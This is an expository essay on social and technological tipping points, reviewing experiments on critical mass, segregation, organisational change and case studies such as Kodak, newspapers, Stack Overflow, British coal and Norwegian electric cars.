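Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of critical mass in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round, software paired the players at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. Each gained $0.10 if the names matched and lost $0.10 if they didn't, though no one's total could fall below zero. Players saw only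 their partner's answer and did not know how large the group was, but every group soon settled on a single name.

Confederates of the researchers then began entering a different name and stuck to it. They made up less than 25 percent of five groups and between 25 and 31 percent of the other five. In the groups with the smaller minorities, an average of 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with the larger minorities, most of the other players switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. According to Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, four confederates had no effect in one group of 20, while five got everyone to switch in another group of the same size.

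The experiment therefore puts the critical mass for this game between 21 and 25 percent. A model in which ordinary players use the name they have heard most often in their last 12 encounters gives a more exact figure of 24.2 percent. Centola and colleagues estimated the memory length of 12 encounters from earlier games on the same website, and the rule correctly predicted about 80 percent of players' choices.

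The model's critical mass can be worked out with one equation. Write C for the committed share of the group and q for the share of encounters in which a player hears the new name. S(q) is the chance that the new name wins a majority of 12 encounters, with a coin toss for ties. The group comes to rest where

q = C + (1 − C) · S(q)

When C is 20 percent, there is a resting point where players hear the new name in about 21 percent of encounters and fewer than 2 percent of the ordinary players use it. This resting point rises as C grows and vanishes when C passes 24.2 percent, leaving full adoption as the only resting point. Granovetter's bell-curve crowd lost its low resting point in the same way, when the two lower crossings merged.

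The critical mass depends heavily on players' memory. In the simulations, it is a little over 10 percent if players remember four encounters and about 40 percent if they remember 100. Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect 25 percent to be universal. Centola's university nevertheless announced in a press release, Sloane's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, that the figure "applies to any kind of movement or initiative".

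### The objection that nobody cared about the name

In *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, Özden (2024) objected that the players had no stake in the old convention. People who eat meat or drive to work have habits, traditions and money invested in doing so, but nobody minds whether a stranger in a photograph is called Mary or Sarah. The game also paid people to agree, while electric cars and meat substitutes often cost more than the products they replace. Özden cited research on reusable cups that put the tipping point at 50 to 65 percent.

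According to the press release, a minority could still overturn the old name when the researchers doubled and then tripled the payment for keeping it. But the paper and its supplement describe a preference for the old name only in simulations, so this does not show how people with a real stake would behave.

The simulations are also less reassuring than the reply suggests. Simulated players multiply how often they have heard each name by what it is worth. If the old name is worth twice as much, a player switches only after hearing the new one in more than eight of the last 12 encounters. With this rule, the equation above gives a critical mass of about 43 percent instead of 24. If the old name is worth three times as much, it is about 53 percent, so the committed group would have to be a majority. Centola and colleagues wrote that a bias towards the old convention would require only marginally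 larger groups, which may be true of a slight bias but not of biases this strong.

A preference for the new convention lowers the critical mass. In the same simulations, a committed group of less than 10 percent is enough if people value the new name twice as much as the old one. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports a similar pattern when language models play the naming game. Some names were more likely than others to become the convention, and overturning them took a larger committed minority. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct models abandoned the weaker name without any committed players. The critical mass for a technology should therefore be smaller when the new product is clearly better, as in the simulated firms of Almirall and colleagues.

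### When groups stay stuck

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In every period, each student met a random partner and chose blue or green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, so blue became the norm. Students' preferences then switched to green one by one, until the whole group would have gained from changing to green. But students paid a penalty if their partner chose the other colour. The penalty grew with the number of people in the group choosing the partner's colour, so the first students to choose green paid the most.

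If b is the gain from choosing the preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty, the critical mass is

0.5 − 0.5 · b/p

The critical mass is the share of the group that must have chosen green before even students who don't expect to influence anyone do better by joining them. It is 30 percent if the gain is 40 percent of the maximum penalty, and 43 percent if the gain is only 14 percent of that penalty.

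All six groups with a critical mass of 43 percent kept choosing blue to the end. All six groups at 30 percent changed to green, as did five of the six at 23 percent. When students could set the penalty themselves, they set it so high that the critical mass averaged 40 percent, and five of six groups kept choosing blue. Andreoni and colleagues had predicted that groups would change if the critical mass was below about 35 percent, because enough people would then be willing to go first. Their model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of these 24 groups.

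Members of the stuck groups all knew how preferences were shifting, but they lacked confidence that others would act. In another six groups with a critical mass of 43 percent, members could state their preferred colour in a poll, and five of the groups changed even though the payments were the same as before. With faster feedback about what others were choosing, only one group in six changed. Members also made fewer attempts to start a change, apparently because would-be leaders quickly saw that few people were following them. When the four people who led the change were offered a reward, three of six groups changed. Similarly, an industry whose firms all want a new technical standard could stay with the old one for years, then switch soon after a trade association publishes a survey of its members.

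The 43 percent in this experiment isn't directly comparable with Centola's 25 percent. Centola's confederates never gave up and had no earnings at stake. Andreoni's students had to find their own leaders, and most of those leaders would have earned more if everyone had kept choosing blue. Real early adopters of a technology are usually more like the students.

### The review that found 25 percent

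In *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) combined experiments, observations and simulations and found an average tipping point near 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 43 percent. They included only studies that covered "complex contagion", in which people need contact with several adopters before they change. About a dozen papers had suitable figures, which yielded 86 results. The average comes from the 59 results in which a new behaviour spread from a minority to a majority.

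The review cannot show how often a minority of 25 percent succeeds, because its average leaves out the cases in which adoption stalled. It also does not independently confirm the laboratory results, since its sample includes Centola's and Andreoni's experiments. Much of the rest of the sample comes from simulations in which the researchers chose the thresholds.

A more serious problem is how Everall and colleagues located the tipping point. They took the share of adopters at the moment when adoption was accelerating fastest, but every S-curve has such a moment. On a logistic curve that rises to 100 percent, it comes at

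A = (3 − √3)/6 ≈ 21 percent

whatever the growth rate, although the logistic curve has no critical mass. A collection of ordinary S-curves would thus give an average not far from the one in the review. Everall and colleagues described their measure as a useful first approximation that still needs a theoretical justification.

They also limited the review to norms, values and behaviour that pass between people, and warned against applying the 25 percent figure to all social systems. There is no good reason to expect it to hold for institutions. A hospital board decides for thousands of employees, and one large customer may matter more to a supplier than fifty small ones. A quarter of an industry's firms may not employ a quarter of its workers or make a quarter of its sales. Contracts and regulations can also keep an organisation on an old system however many others have left it.

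### How networks and time move the critical mass

The critical mass can also change when people's contacts change but their preferences don't. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated people on grids and on networks with mostly local links and a few long-distance ones. Ordinary people adopted whichever convention had recently been more common among their neighbours. Committed people never changed their minds but could swap places with a neighbour. Even modest movement sharply reduced the committed share needed to convert the majority, because the committed people reached more neighbourhoods.

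In many settings, the committed minority eventually converted everyone, so the critical share partly reflected how long the simulation ran. In Centola's model, even a small committed group will also win by chance given unlimited time, but below 24 percent the old name lasts so long that it is effectively stable. A technology that seems stuck below its critical mass may therefore just be spreading very slowly.

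Meeting in groups instead of pairs also affects the critical mass. In the model in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), the critical mass could be very small if people had a limited tendency to change their views, and it depended on group size in a complex way. Together with the effects of memory and preferences, these results suggest that researchers would have to estimate the critical mass separately for each technology and population.

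### Measuring individual thresholds

One way to test for a critical mass is to measure people's thresholds for adoption. In *Social Network Thresholds in the Diffusion of Innovations* (1996), the public health researcher Thomas Valente estimated them from records of when Illinois doctors first prescribed tetracycline, Korean women took up family planning and Brazilian farmers planted hybrid corn. He defined a person's threshold as the share of their contacts who had already adopted when they did. A doctor who first prescribed the drug after three of five named colleagues had done so would have a threshold of 60 percent. Some people who adopted late for their community had low thresholds, because their own contacts adopted even later.

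But this measure records how many contacts had already adopted, whether or not they had any influence. Suppose everyone in a village adopts on a random date and ignores everyone else. The first adopters will have almost no contacts who had already adopted and the last will have many, so the estimated thresholds will still range from 0 to 100 percent. Even when influence is real, someone who was ready to adopt at 20 percent but took a year to do so may appear to have a threshold of 50 percent.

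Survey experiments avoid this problem by varying the social support that people see. Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani used this method for energy policies and messaging apps (University of Zurich, *New study from our team shows how measuring “thresholds for change”*). If someone rejects a new app when told that 40 percent of other people use it but chooses it when told that 60 percent do, their threshold lies in between. idw's *Why Some People Change Only When Enough Others Do* (2026) reports that thresholds varied widely between people. The team then simulated campaigns on real social networks to test whether knowing people's thresholds would help a new behaviour spread. Slee said cascade theories lacked this kind of measurement, taken before the event. But the choices were hypothetical, and participants didn't have to persuade their families to install the app they picked.

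Everall and colleagues describe another survey, in which Janas and others asked 4,086 Americans what share of other people would have to support affirmative action before they would do so themselves. Many answers were near the two extremes, meaning that these respondents would support or oppose it whatever others did. Granovetter had said that thresholds of this kind would count against his model. They may be more common for divisive political questions than for messaging apps, but they show that researchers cannot assume that thresholds are spread smoothly.

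### A jump in American neighbourhoods

Research on segregation brought the term "tipping point" into social science and also provides one of the most direct field tests of a critical mass. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein used census data on neighbourhoods in American cities from 1970 to 2000. For each city, they looked for a minority share above which white population growth over the next ten years dropped abruptly. This search can find an apparent break by chance, so they used some of a city's neighbourhoods to locate the break and the others to test it.

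"Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation" (Card, Mas and Rothstein, 2008) found that in most cities, growth in a neighborhood's white population fell sharply once the minority share passed a threshold, which ranged from 5 to 20 percent across cities. The threshold was higher in cities where white residents had more tolerant racial attitudes. House prices and rents showed little sign of a similar break at that point.

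Neighbourhoods just below and just above the break had almost the same make-up at the start, so gradual differences between them can't easily explain why they later changed so differently. This is much stronger evidence for a threshold than a steep adoption curve would be. But the break is in the amount of change over a decade, so a neighbourhood that had tipped could still change gradually from year to year.

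The economist William Easterly found less support for tipping in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (2009), using data from the same decades. More white residents left neighbourhoods that were initially almost all white than left mixed ones, which is hard to reconcile with a simple tipping model. Both results can hold, because Easterly tested the overall pattern of change, while Card and his colleagues looked for a break at a different point in each city. White residents may have responded to a local threshold while many also left for other reasons, such as new suburbs.

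Everall and colleagues also mention a field experiment in Honduran villages, where researchers tried to spread health practices by teaching them to some residents. Adoption rose strongly once the researchers had taught 20 to 30 percent, for some ways of choosing whom to teach. This is closer to technology adoption, but a large response to teaching does not show that the practices would have kept spreading without more teaching.

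### Solar panels and the limits of peer influence

Solar panels are good for studying influence between neighbours because passers-by can see them. In *Peer Effects in the Diffusion of Solar Photovoltaic Panels* (2012), Bryan Bollinger and Kenneth Gillingham studied installations in California. Neighbours can see the panels only once they are installed, some time after a household decides to buy them. Bollinger and Gillingham used this delay to help separate the influence of existing panels from causes that neighbours share, such as similar incomes. One additional installation in a zip code raised the probability of another adoption there by 0.78 percentage points.

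This is good evidence of contagion, but it does not establish a critical mass. Suppose 10 percent of households would want panels if none of their neighbours had them, and every extra 10 percentage points of adoption persuades another 4 percent of households. Adoption then settles where

A = 0.10 + 0.4 · A

which gives about 17 percent. Influence between neighbours accounts for two fifths of that adoption, yet there is no tipping point. If a temporary subsidy raised the share to 60 percent, it would drift back to 17 percent as panels wore out and some owners chose not to replace them.

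This example has no critical mass, because a critical mass would need a feedback gain above 1 over some range of adoption, and the gain here is 0.4 at every level.

An average effect, such as the one for California, can't show whether the gain is higher at some levels of adoption than at others. Researchers would need to estimate the gain separately in places where 2, 10 and 30 percent of homes have panels, and to know how long each installation keeps influencing the neighbours. They could also use Card and his colleagues' method to look for a share of homes with panels above which new installations suddenly increase.

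## How organisations convert or collapse

An organisation may convert or fail suddenly even if its staff and customers changed their minds gradually. Households decide one at a time whether to install solar panels, but a company's managers can change how thousands of people work with a single decision. Managers can also keep an old business going for years after customers begin to leave, until the money runs out.

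### Bursts of change inside firms

Organisation researchers took the term "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontologists, who use it for species that hardly change for long periods and then change quickly. In organisations, the term describes long periods of small adjustments that alternate with short bursts in which strategy, structure and the distribution of power change together. These parts depend on each other, so changing one alone achieves little. A firm that pays and promotes its managers for regional sales won't gain much by reorganising around customer types unless it changes pay and promotion too.

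Romanelli and Tushman (1994), in *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, tested whether companies transform in bursts or gradually, using 25 American minicomputer makers founded in the late 1960s. They counted a transformation as a burst if strategy, structure and the distribution of power all changed substantially within two years, and as gradual if the changes took longer. A large majority of the transformations were bursts. Small changes did not add up to a transformation over time, and bursts were more likely after a major change in the industry or the arrival of a new chief executive.

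Some changes will fall close together by chance. If three changes happen at unrelated times within a period of T years, the probability that all three fall within w years of each other is

3(w/T)² − 2(w/T)³

For a two-year window, this gives 26 percent if the period is six years and 10 percent if it is ten. A large majority is well above either figure, so the changes were probably connected. But that may be because one new chief executive ordered all of them, not because one change set off the others.

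The result also depends on what counts as a substantial change. Girod and Whittington (2015), in *Change Escalation Processes and Complex Adaptive Systems*, used a measure of structure based on Romanelli and Tushman's. They sorted senior managers' titles into categories, such as regions, products and functions, and added up how much each category's share had changed since the previous year:

change ratio = Σ |share this year − share last year|

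Girod and Whittington counted any change that scored above 0.30 as a restructuring. Ford scored 0.63 in 1999, when it gave regional managers a place at the top of the company, and 0.24 in 2003, when it merged its North and Latin American operations, so only the first change qualified. Interviews with executives supported the cut-off, but any cut-off splits a continuous scale into two kinds of change.

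Girod and Whittington followed 50 of the largest American industrial firms and found that each restructured about once every six years. Smaller changes, such as merging or splitting divisions, happened about three times a year. A burst of these smaller changes in one year made a restructuring more likely three years later, but a slow accumulation ordinarily did not. They tested delays of one to four years, which increased the likelihood of finding an effect by chance, though the three-year effect was significant at the 1 percent level in their fullest model.

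If changes in one division force changes in the next, firms with closely related businesses should be the most likely to go from small changes to large ones. Girod and Whittington found no such pattern. They inferred how related the businesses were from industry codes, which may miss the connections that matter, but the result gives little support to the idea that change cascades through a firm.

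Sudden transformations were also less dominant in banking, a calmer industry. Wischnevsky and Damanpour (2005), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation*, repeated the minicomputer test on 50 American bank holding companies from 1975 to 1995 and found that sudden and gradual transformations were both common. Major shifts in regulation made sudden transformations more likely, as did a new chief executive from outside the company. Severe losses made transformation less likely, contrary to the view that crises force change. Banks that transformed suddenly did not perform significantly better or worse afterwards.

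Outside events can make many organisations change at about the same time. Meyer, Brooks and Goes were preparing to interview the heads of 30 hospitals when, within six weeks, two of the hospitals merged, other organisations acquired three, and seven chief executives were replaced. If hospital chief executives stay five years on average, we would expect fewer than one of the 30 to leave in any six weeks. The researchers had planned to study how hospitals adapt towards a stable state, and what they found did not fit their theory.

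### Firms that change all the time

Many successful companies seem never to have a revolution. In *The Art of Continuous Change*, Brown and Eisenhardt (1997) give the example of Hewlett-Packard, which moved from instruments to computers through a rapid succession of new products. They conducted 81 interviews at nine computer firms between 1993 and 1995 and compared one business unit at each of six firms, three with successful sets of products and three without.

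The successful units gave people clear responsibilities and priorities but left them free to work out the designs. They tried many cheap experiments, and they moved from one project to the next at regular intervals instead of waiting for a crisis. On average, more than 90 percent of their projects were on schedule. In one of the less successful units, three of the five projects were late. Another had a thorough strategic plan but kept getting stuck on problems with its current products.

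The study cannot show how common continuous change is, because Brown and Eisenhardt chose the cases for their contrasting results and left out three firms with middling results. They also looked at products, whereas Romanelli and Tushman looked at strategy, structure and power. A company can replace its products every year and reorganise its management once a decade, so both descriptions may fit the same firm.

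Even a real burst of change may follow long preparation. One of the successful units, which Brown and Eisenhardt call Cruising, took several years to build its new way of working, one piece at a time. American telephone exchanges needed years of preparation for a changeover that took minutes. Factories often waited decades after installing electric motors to rearrange the work around them.

### How a slow decline ends in a sudden failure

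Failure can be abrupt for a much simpler reason. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100, fixed costs of 70 and variable costs equal to 20 percent of revenue. Fixed costs, such as buildings and machinery, stay the same however much the firm sells. If R is revenue, then

profit = 0.8 · R − 70

The firm starts with a profit of 10. If revenue falls by 5 percent a year, profits disappear in the third year. The last column shows the same firm with interest payments of 5 a year.

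| Year | Revenue | Profit without debt | Profit with debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 95.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 90.3 | 2.2 | −2.8 |
| 3 | 85.7 | −1.4 | −6.4 |
| 4 | 81.5 | −4.8 | −9.8 |
| 5 | 77.4 | −8.1 | −13.1 |
| 6 | 73.5 | −11.2 | −16.2 |

Without debt, the firm makes its first loss when revenue has dropped only 14 percent. It can carry on for as long as it has cash. If it has 20 in reserve and has paid its earlier profits to its owners, its cash runs out in the sixth year without debt and in the fifth with debt. Lenders may force it to close sooner by refusing to renew a loan.

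When the firm closes, it still has almost three quarters of its original sales. If nobody takes over the business, those sales disappear at once, although none of the remaining customers had decided to leave. A chart of the product's use would show a gradual decline and then a sudden drop, even though customers did not influence one another. Managers can postpone the drop by cutting fixed costs as fast as revenue falls, but it is hard to close half a factory if all the products pass through the same machines.

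A platform, such as a marketplace or a messaging service, can collapse in a different way, because its users are there for each other. Suppose that on a question-and-answer website, each 1 percent fall in the number of people answering reduces the number of questions by a percent, and each 1 percent fall in questions reduces the number of people answering by b percent. If a rival takes away 10 percent of the questions, the total fall is roughly

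10 / (1 − a · b) percent

When a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, questions fall by about 17 percent and then level off. When a · b reaches 1, the decline sustains itself even if the rival shuts down.

The two kinds of collapse should look different before the end. A firm with high fixed costs can lose customers at a constant rate until the day it closes. On a platform that is tipping, the share of remaining users who leave each month should rise while the service is still working normally. A rising share doesn't prove that a platform is tipping, though, since a rival that keeps improving would have the same effect.

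### Film makers after the peak

Kodak is the most familiar example of a company destroyed by a new technology. Its engineer Steve Sasson built a digital camera in 1975, but film remained a good business for another 25 years. According to Kodak's Japanese rival Fujifilm, world demand for photographic film peaked in 2000 and fell by more than 90 percent over the next ten years. The decline averaged more than 20 percent a year, which was steep enough to ruin a film factory, but it was spread over a decade.

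Kodak's revenue fell more slowly, from about $16 billion in 1996 to $6 billion in 2011. Part of the drop came from selling businesses, including its medical imaging division in 2007. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on January 19, 2012, after months of trying to raise cash by selling patents. It listed debts of about $6.8 billion and assets of $5.1 billion. Demand for film had already been falling for more than a decade, so the timing of the filing reflects Kodak's finances far more than any sudden switch to digital by photographers.

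Kodak also adopted digital cameras, and in 2005 it sold more of them in the United States than any other company. Willy Shih, who ran its consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, argued in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that the harder problem was competition. Few companies could make colour film, but many could buy the parts for a digital camera. Kodak could therefore sell digital cameras and still lose most of the profit it had made from film.

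Other makers of photographic film faced much the same market but failed or left it at very different times. Polaroid, which depended on instant film and had large debts, filed for bankruptcy in October 2001. AgfaPhoto became insolvent in May 2005, about six months after its parent company sold it. Konica Minolta announced in January 2006 that it would leave the photography business, but it continued to make office equipment.

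Fujifilm survived even though, as *The Economist* reported in 2012, film had gone from 60 percent of its profits in 2000 to almost nothing. It closed film plants, cut thousands of jobs and expanded into other areas, including medical equipment and the thin films used in flat screens. If demand for film had determined when companies failed, these companies should have failed at about the same time.

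The decline of film was probably partly self-reinforcing. As fewer people used film, shops stopped developing it, which made it less convenient for those who still did. But digital cameras and then camera phones were also getting better and cheaper every year, and sales figures alone cannot separate the two effects.

### Newspapers and classified advertising

American newspapers used to earn much of their money from classified advertisements for jobs, homes and cars. The Newspaper Association of America put print classified revenue at $19.6 billion in 2000, about 40 percent of all print advertising revenue. It was still $17.3 billion in 2005, ten years after Craig Newmark started Craigslist, a website where most such advertisements are free. By 2009 print classified revenue had fallen to $6.2 billion.

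This looks more like tipping than film does, but the timing suggests that the housing crash and deep recession sped up a longer decline. The yearly fall grew from 2 percent in 2006 to about 17 percent in 2007, 30 percent in 2008 and 38 percent in 2009, as employers had few jobs to advertise and dealers sold fewer cars. In 2010 the fall was only about 9 percent, and a self-reinforcing collapse has no obvious reason to slow down when a recession ends. Revenue did not recover with the economy, probably because advertisers who had left for cheaper websites had no reason to come back. By 2012 it was down to $4.6 billion.

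Newspapers are also platforms, because advertisers want readers and some readers want advertisements. Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, measured Craigslist's effect on newspapers by using its arrival in different cities at different times. After it arrived, newspapers that relied heavily on classifieds cut their classified rates by 20.7 percent relative to other papers and raised subscription prices by 3.3 percent. Their circulation fell by 4.4 percent, and the price of their other advertisements by 3.1 percent. Losing one group of customers therefore affected the others, but the later changes were much smaller than the first. A feedback gain well below 1 would produce this pattern.

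Debt again strongly affected when companies failed. The Tribune Company, owner of the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times*, filed for bankruptcy in December 2008 with about $13 billion of debt, a year after a buyout financed with borrowed money. McClatchy, another large newspaper group, did not file until February 2020. Bankruptcy did not necessarily mean closure. Tribune's lenders lost money, but its newspapers kept publishing. The *Rocky Mountain News* in Denver, which lost $16 million in 2008, closed in February 2009.

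### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is closer to a pure platform. It received more than 200,000 questions a month in early 2014 and roughly half as many by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The developer Eric Holscher counted 108,563 questions that month and 25,566 in December 2024, a fall of 76 percent.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much of the early fall was due to ChatGPT. It compares Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then much worse at mathematics. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent relative to these sites within six months. This is good evidence that an outside technology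 caused much of the initial drop.

It is less clear whether departures then caused further departures. Holscher's figures imply that questions fell by about 50 percent a year from late 2022 to the end of 2024. The trade news site DevClass reported 3,862 questions in December 2025, 78 percent fewer than a year earlier. The proportional decline had accelerated, as expected on a platform that is tipping. But AI models also became much better at programming in 2025, which could have caused the same acceleration without any feedback.

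The type of community also seems to matter. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* that Stack Overflow lost activity after ChatGPT appeared, while programming communities on Reddit did not. They attributed the difference to stronger social ties on Reddit. People who visit for company as well as answers have less reason to leave when a chatbot can answer their questions. Stack Overflow's old answers also remain online, so the remaining users lose less when someone leaves than they would on a messaging service.

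Researchers could test whether departures were causing more departures, or whether people were leaving because AI had improved, by checking if the remaining questions went unanswered for longer. If experts were leaving faster than the people who needed them, waiting times should rise and drive more people away, but they might not change if people had simply found a better source of answers.

The company survived the collapse in questions on its public forum. It dismissed 28 percent of its staff in October 2023, but it also sold software to businesses and, in 2024, made deals giving Google and OpenAI access to its archive. By the end of 2025, the forum's monthly questions had fallen by more than 95 percent since ChatGPT's release, a steeper fall than film demand saw in the decade after 2000, but the site was still running and no bankruptcy had marked the decline.

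### The closure of decomp.dev

The website decomp.dev closed while the activity it tracked was growing. It followed volunteers as they rebuilt the source code of video games from the finished programs, which hobbyists call decompilation. A group could spend years on one game. The site started in 2024, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, and its progress bars were meant to keep contributors motivated.

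AI made decompiling video games much faster. In December 2025 the developer Simon Willison described how a project to decompile *Snowboard Kids 2* sped up sharply after its leader adopted a new process with Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic. On October 15, 2026, Encounter, the pseudonymous administrator of a video game reverse engineering site, announced that the site was shutting down. Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, for 404 Media, that Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects people led and which were mostly the work of AI.

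In the statement quoted in VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter accepted that AI could speed up decompilation when people used it well, but complained about outsiders who copied unfinished projects, completed them with AI and contributed little to the originals. Others rushed out barely working versions of games that volunteers were still decoding. Encounter concluded that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken".

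Volunteers may put in less effort if they expect a stranger to finish their project first, and each one who leaves may make the next more dependent on AI, which could create a feedback loop. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reports that some decompilation communities have given up altogether. But without counts of active volunteers, nobody can tell whether departures caused more departures or many people reacted separately to the same new tools.

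Demand for decompiled games had not disappeared, and Koebler describes an explosion of new projects on Reddit as the site closed. One administrator's decision set the date, and the closure was only partial. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) reports that the site disabled its public index but will keep its records of existing projects. A headline about a community shutting down therefore describes a larger change than the one that can be dated.

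### Disruption theory and its test

The best-known general theory of such failures comes from the business scholar Clayton Christensen. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he argued that established firms keep improving their products for their most demanding customers until the products are better than most people need. A newcomer starts with something simpler and usually worse, sells it to people the established firms don't much care about, and improves it. The established firms give up their least profitable customers first, which can raise their profit margins for a while. By the time the newcomer's product is good enough for the main market, the established firms may be too late to respond.

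In Christensen's theory, each customer switches once the new product is good enough for them, whether or not others have switched. Customers with similar needs will therefore switch at about the same time, as in the falling-cost model, without any critical mass. Christensen also used the theory to forecast a rapid move to online teaching in schools.

King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, checked 77 examples that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used in their books. They asked 79 industry experts whether the examples fit four parts of the theory: the established firms were improving their products, those products became better than customers needed, the firms could have responded, and they faltered because of the newcomer. Only seven examples, or 9 percent, fit all four.

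A strict four-part test is hard to pass. If each part were present in 60 percent of the 77 cases, independently of the others, only about ten cases would have all four. The result shows that most of the examples used to persuade managers do not illustrate the whole mechanism, and that firms often failed for other reasons. The theory may still be right about parts of the other 70 cases.

Christensen et al. (2018) replied that the theory's core concepts remained widely misunderstood, despite its popularity. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Christensen, Raynor and Rory McDonald stressed that disruption is a process and that a disruptive newcomer can fail. On that reading, a case need not end with the collapse of an established firm. This is a fair objection to the fourth part of the test, but it also makes the theory less useful for explaining collapses. The charge of misunderstanding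 has limited force against a test that took its cases from Christensen's own books.

Sood and Tellis followed 36 technologies in seven markets rather than starting from famous failures. They distinguished new technologies that were initially worse than the dominant one from those that were initially better. The initially worse ones rarely disrupted established firms, which introduced them as often as newcomers did. Old and new technologies often coexisted for a long time. Their evidence suggests that the pattern Christensen described does occur, but is much less common than its reputation implies.

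### The companies nobody remembers

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often technology destroys companies. Suppose 100 established firms face a new technology and 20 fail. If business writers describe 16 of the failures but only 8 of the 80 survivors, two thirds of the published cases will be failures, although only one in five firms failed. Kodak is a standard example in business schools, while Konica Minolta's exit from photography is much less well known because the company survived it.

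People can also forget the firms that failed. The list *91 US minicomputer company attempts from 1968 to 1982* includes 49 start-ups that remained independent. Two of them grew strongly and were still growing when the list was compiled, eight slowed down or found small niches, and 39 stopped making minicomputers. Few of those 39 are remembered as victims of anything. Most new firms in a crowded industry fail, so a technological revolution isn't needed to explain their failures.

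Such losses also matter for the evidence on bursts. Researchers who measure structural change from annual reports need several years of reports from each firm. A company that tried to change everything at once and closed within a year may leave too few reports to be counted, while one that adapted slowly and survived will appear in full. Sudden changes could therefore make up a different share of recorded transformations than of attempted ones, and researchers cannot tell from the surviving records how large the difference is.

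## Whether coal's decline and electric cars' rise were tipping points

Many of the boldest claims about tipping points in technology come from researchers who want to speed up the move away from fossil fuels. Their favourite examples are Britain, which has stopped burning coal for electricity, and Norway, where almost all new cars are electric. *Upward-scaling tipping cascades to meet climate goals* (Sharpe and Lenton, 2021) argued that both countries had crossed tipping points in prices. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* (Lenton, Powell and colleagues, 2025) dates Britain's to some time after 2012 and Norway's to around 2012.

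The table gives coal's share of British electricity and the share of new cars that run only on batteries, from national energy statistics and registration records.

| Year | Coal, UK | Electric cars, Norway | Electric cars, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39% | 3% | 0% |
| 2013 | 36% | 6% | 0% |
| 2014 | 30% | 13% | 0% |
| 2015 | 22% | 17% | 0% |
| 2016 | 9% | 16% | 0% |
| 2017 | 7% | 21% | 1% |
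| 2018 | 5% | 31% | 1% |
| 2019 | 2% | 42% | 2% |
| 2020 | 2% | 54% | 7% |
| 2021 | 2% | 65% | 14% |
| 2022 | 2% | 79% | 18% |
| 2023 | 1% | 82% | 18% |
| 2024 | 1% | 89% | 14% |
| 2025 | 0% | 96% | 19% |

### Coal power in Britain

British power stations paid for their carbon emissions through both the European Union's emissions market and a national tax, which was £9 per tonne of carbon dioxide from April 2013 and £18 from April 2015. From late 2015 until 2018, the combined price was high enough to make gas cheaper to burn than coal. Electricity markets use the cheapest stations first, so gas-fired stations were used before coal-fired ones. The coal stations ran for fewer hours, lost money and closed. Sharpe and Lenton count the change in the order of use as one tipping point and the loss of profitability as a second, and report that coal use fell by about 75 percent in about five years.

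The yearly figures support the view that price was important. Coal's share fell by 13 percentage points in 2016, the first full year in which gas was cheaper. The odds that a unit of electricity came from coal fell by 65 percent that year, compared with 34 percent the year before and 24 percent the year after. But coal had already lost 17 points between 2012 and 2015, which Sharpe and Lenton attribute to renewables, air quality rules and carbon pricing. The air quality rules let owners of some old stations avoid fitting pollution controls if they limited the stations' running hours and closed them by the end of 2015.

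The evidence for self-reinforcing feedback is weaker. When a coal station closes, the remaining ones face less competition, which should help them survive. Each station's own fixed costs can explain its losses, as with a film factory that is losing customers. Coal stations also had similar costs, so a modest price change could make many of them unprofitable at about the same time. Gas-fired power stations had spare capacity to replace them, so the switch required little reorganisation.

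Coal's decline passes the test of persistence. Sharpe and Lenton noted that higher gas prices could lead generators to use coal before gas again. Gas prices soared in 2021 and 2022, but coal's share stayed at about 2 percent. By then owners had demolished many coal stations, and the government had set a date for ending coal power. The last station closed in September 2024. The outside-push view explains most of this case, because taxes and rules set the timing, and demolition and the legal deadline made the change last.

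### Electric cars in Norway

Norway taxes petrol cars heavily and has exempted electric ones from most of those taxes. Mey, Mangalagiu and Lilliestam compare the 2022 prices of two versions of the Volkswagen Golf in *Anticipating socio-technical tipping points*. The petrol version cost €22,046 to import and the electric version €33,037. Taxes and fees added €12,030 to the petrol car but only €249 to the electric one, which made the electric car €790 cheaper to buy.

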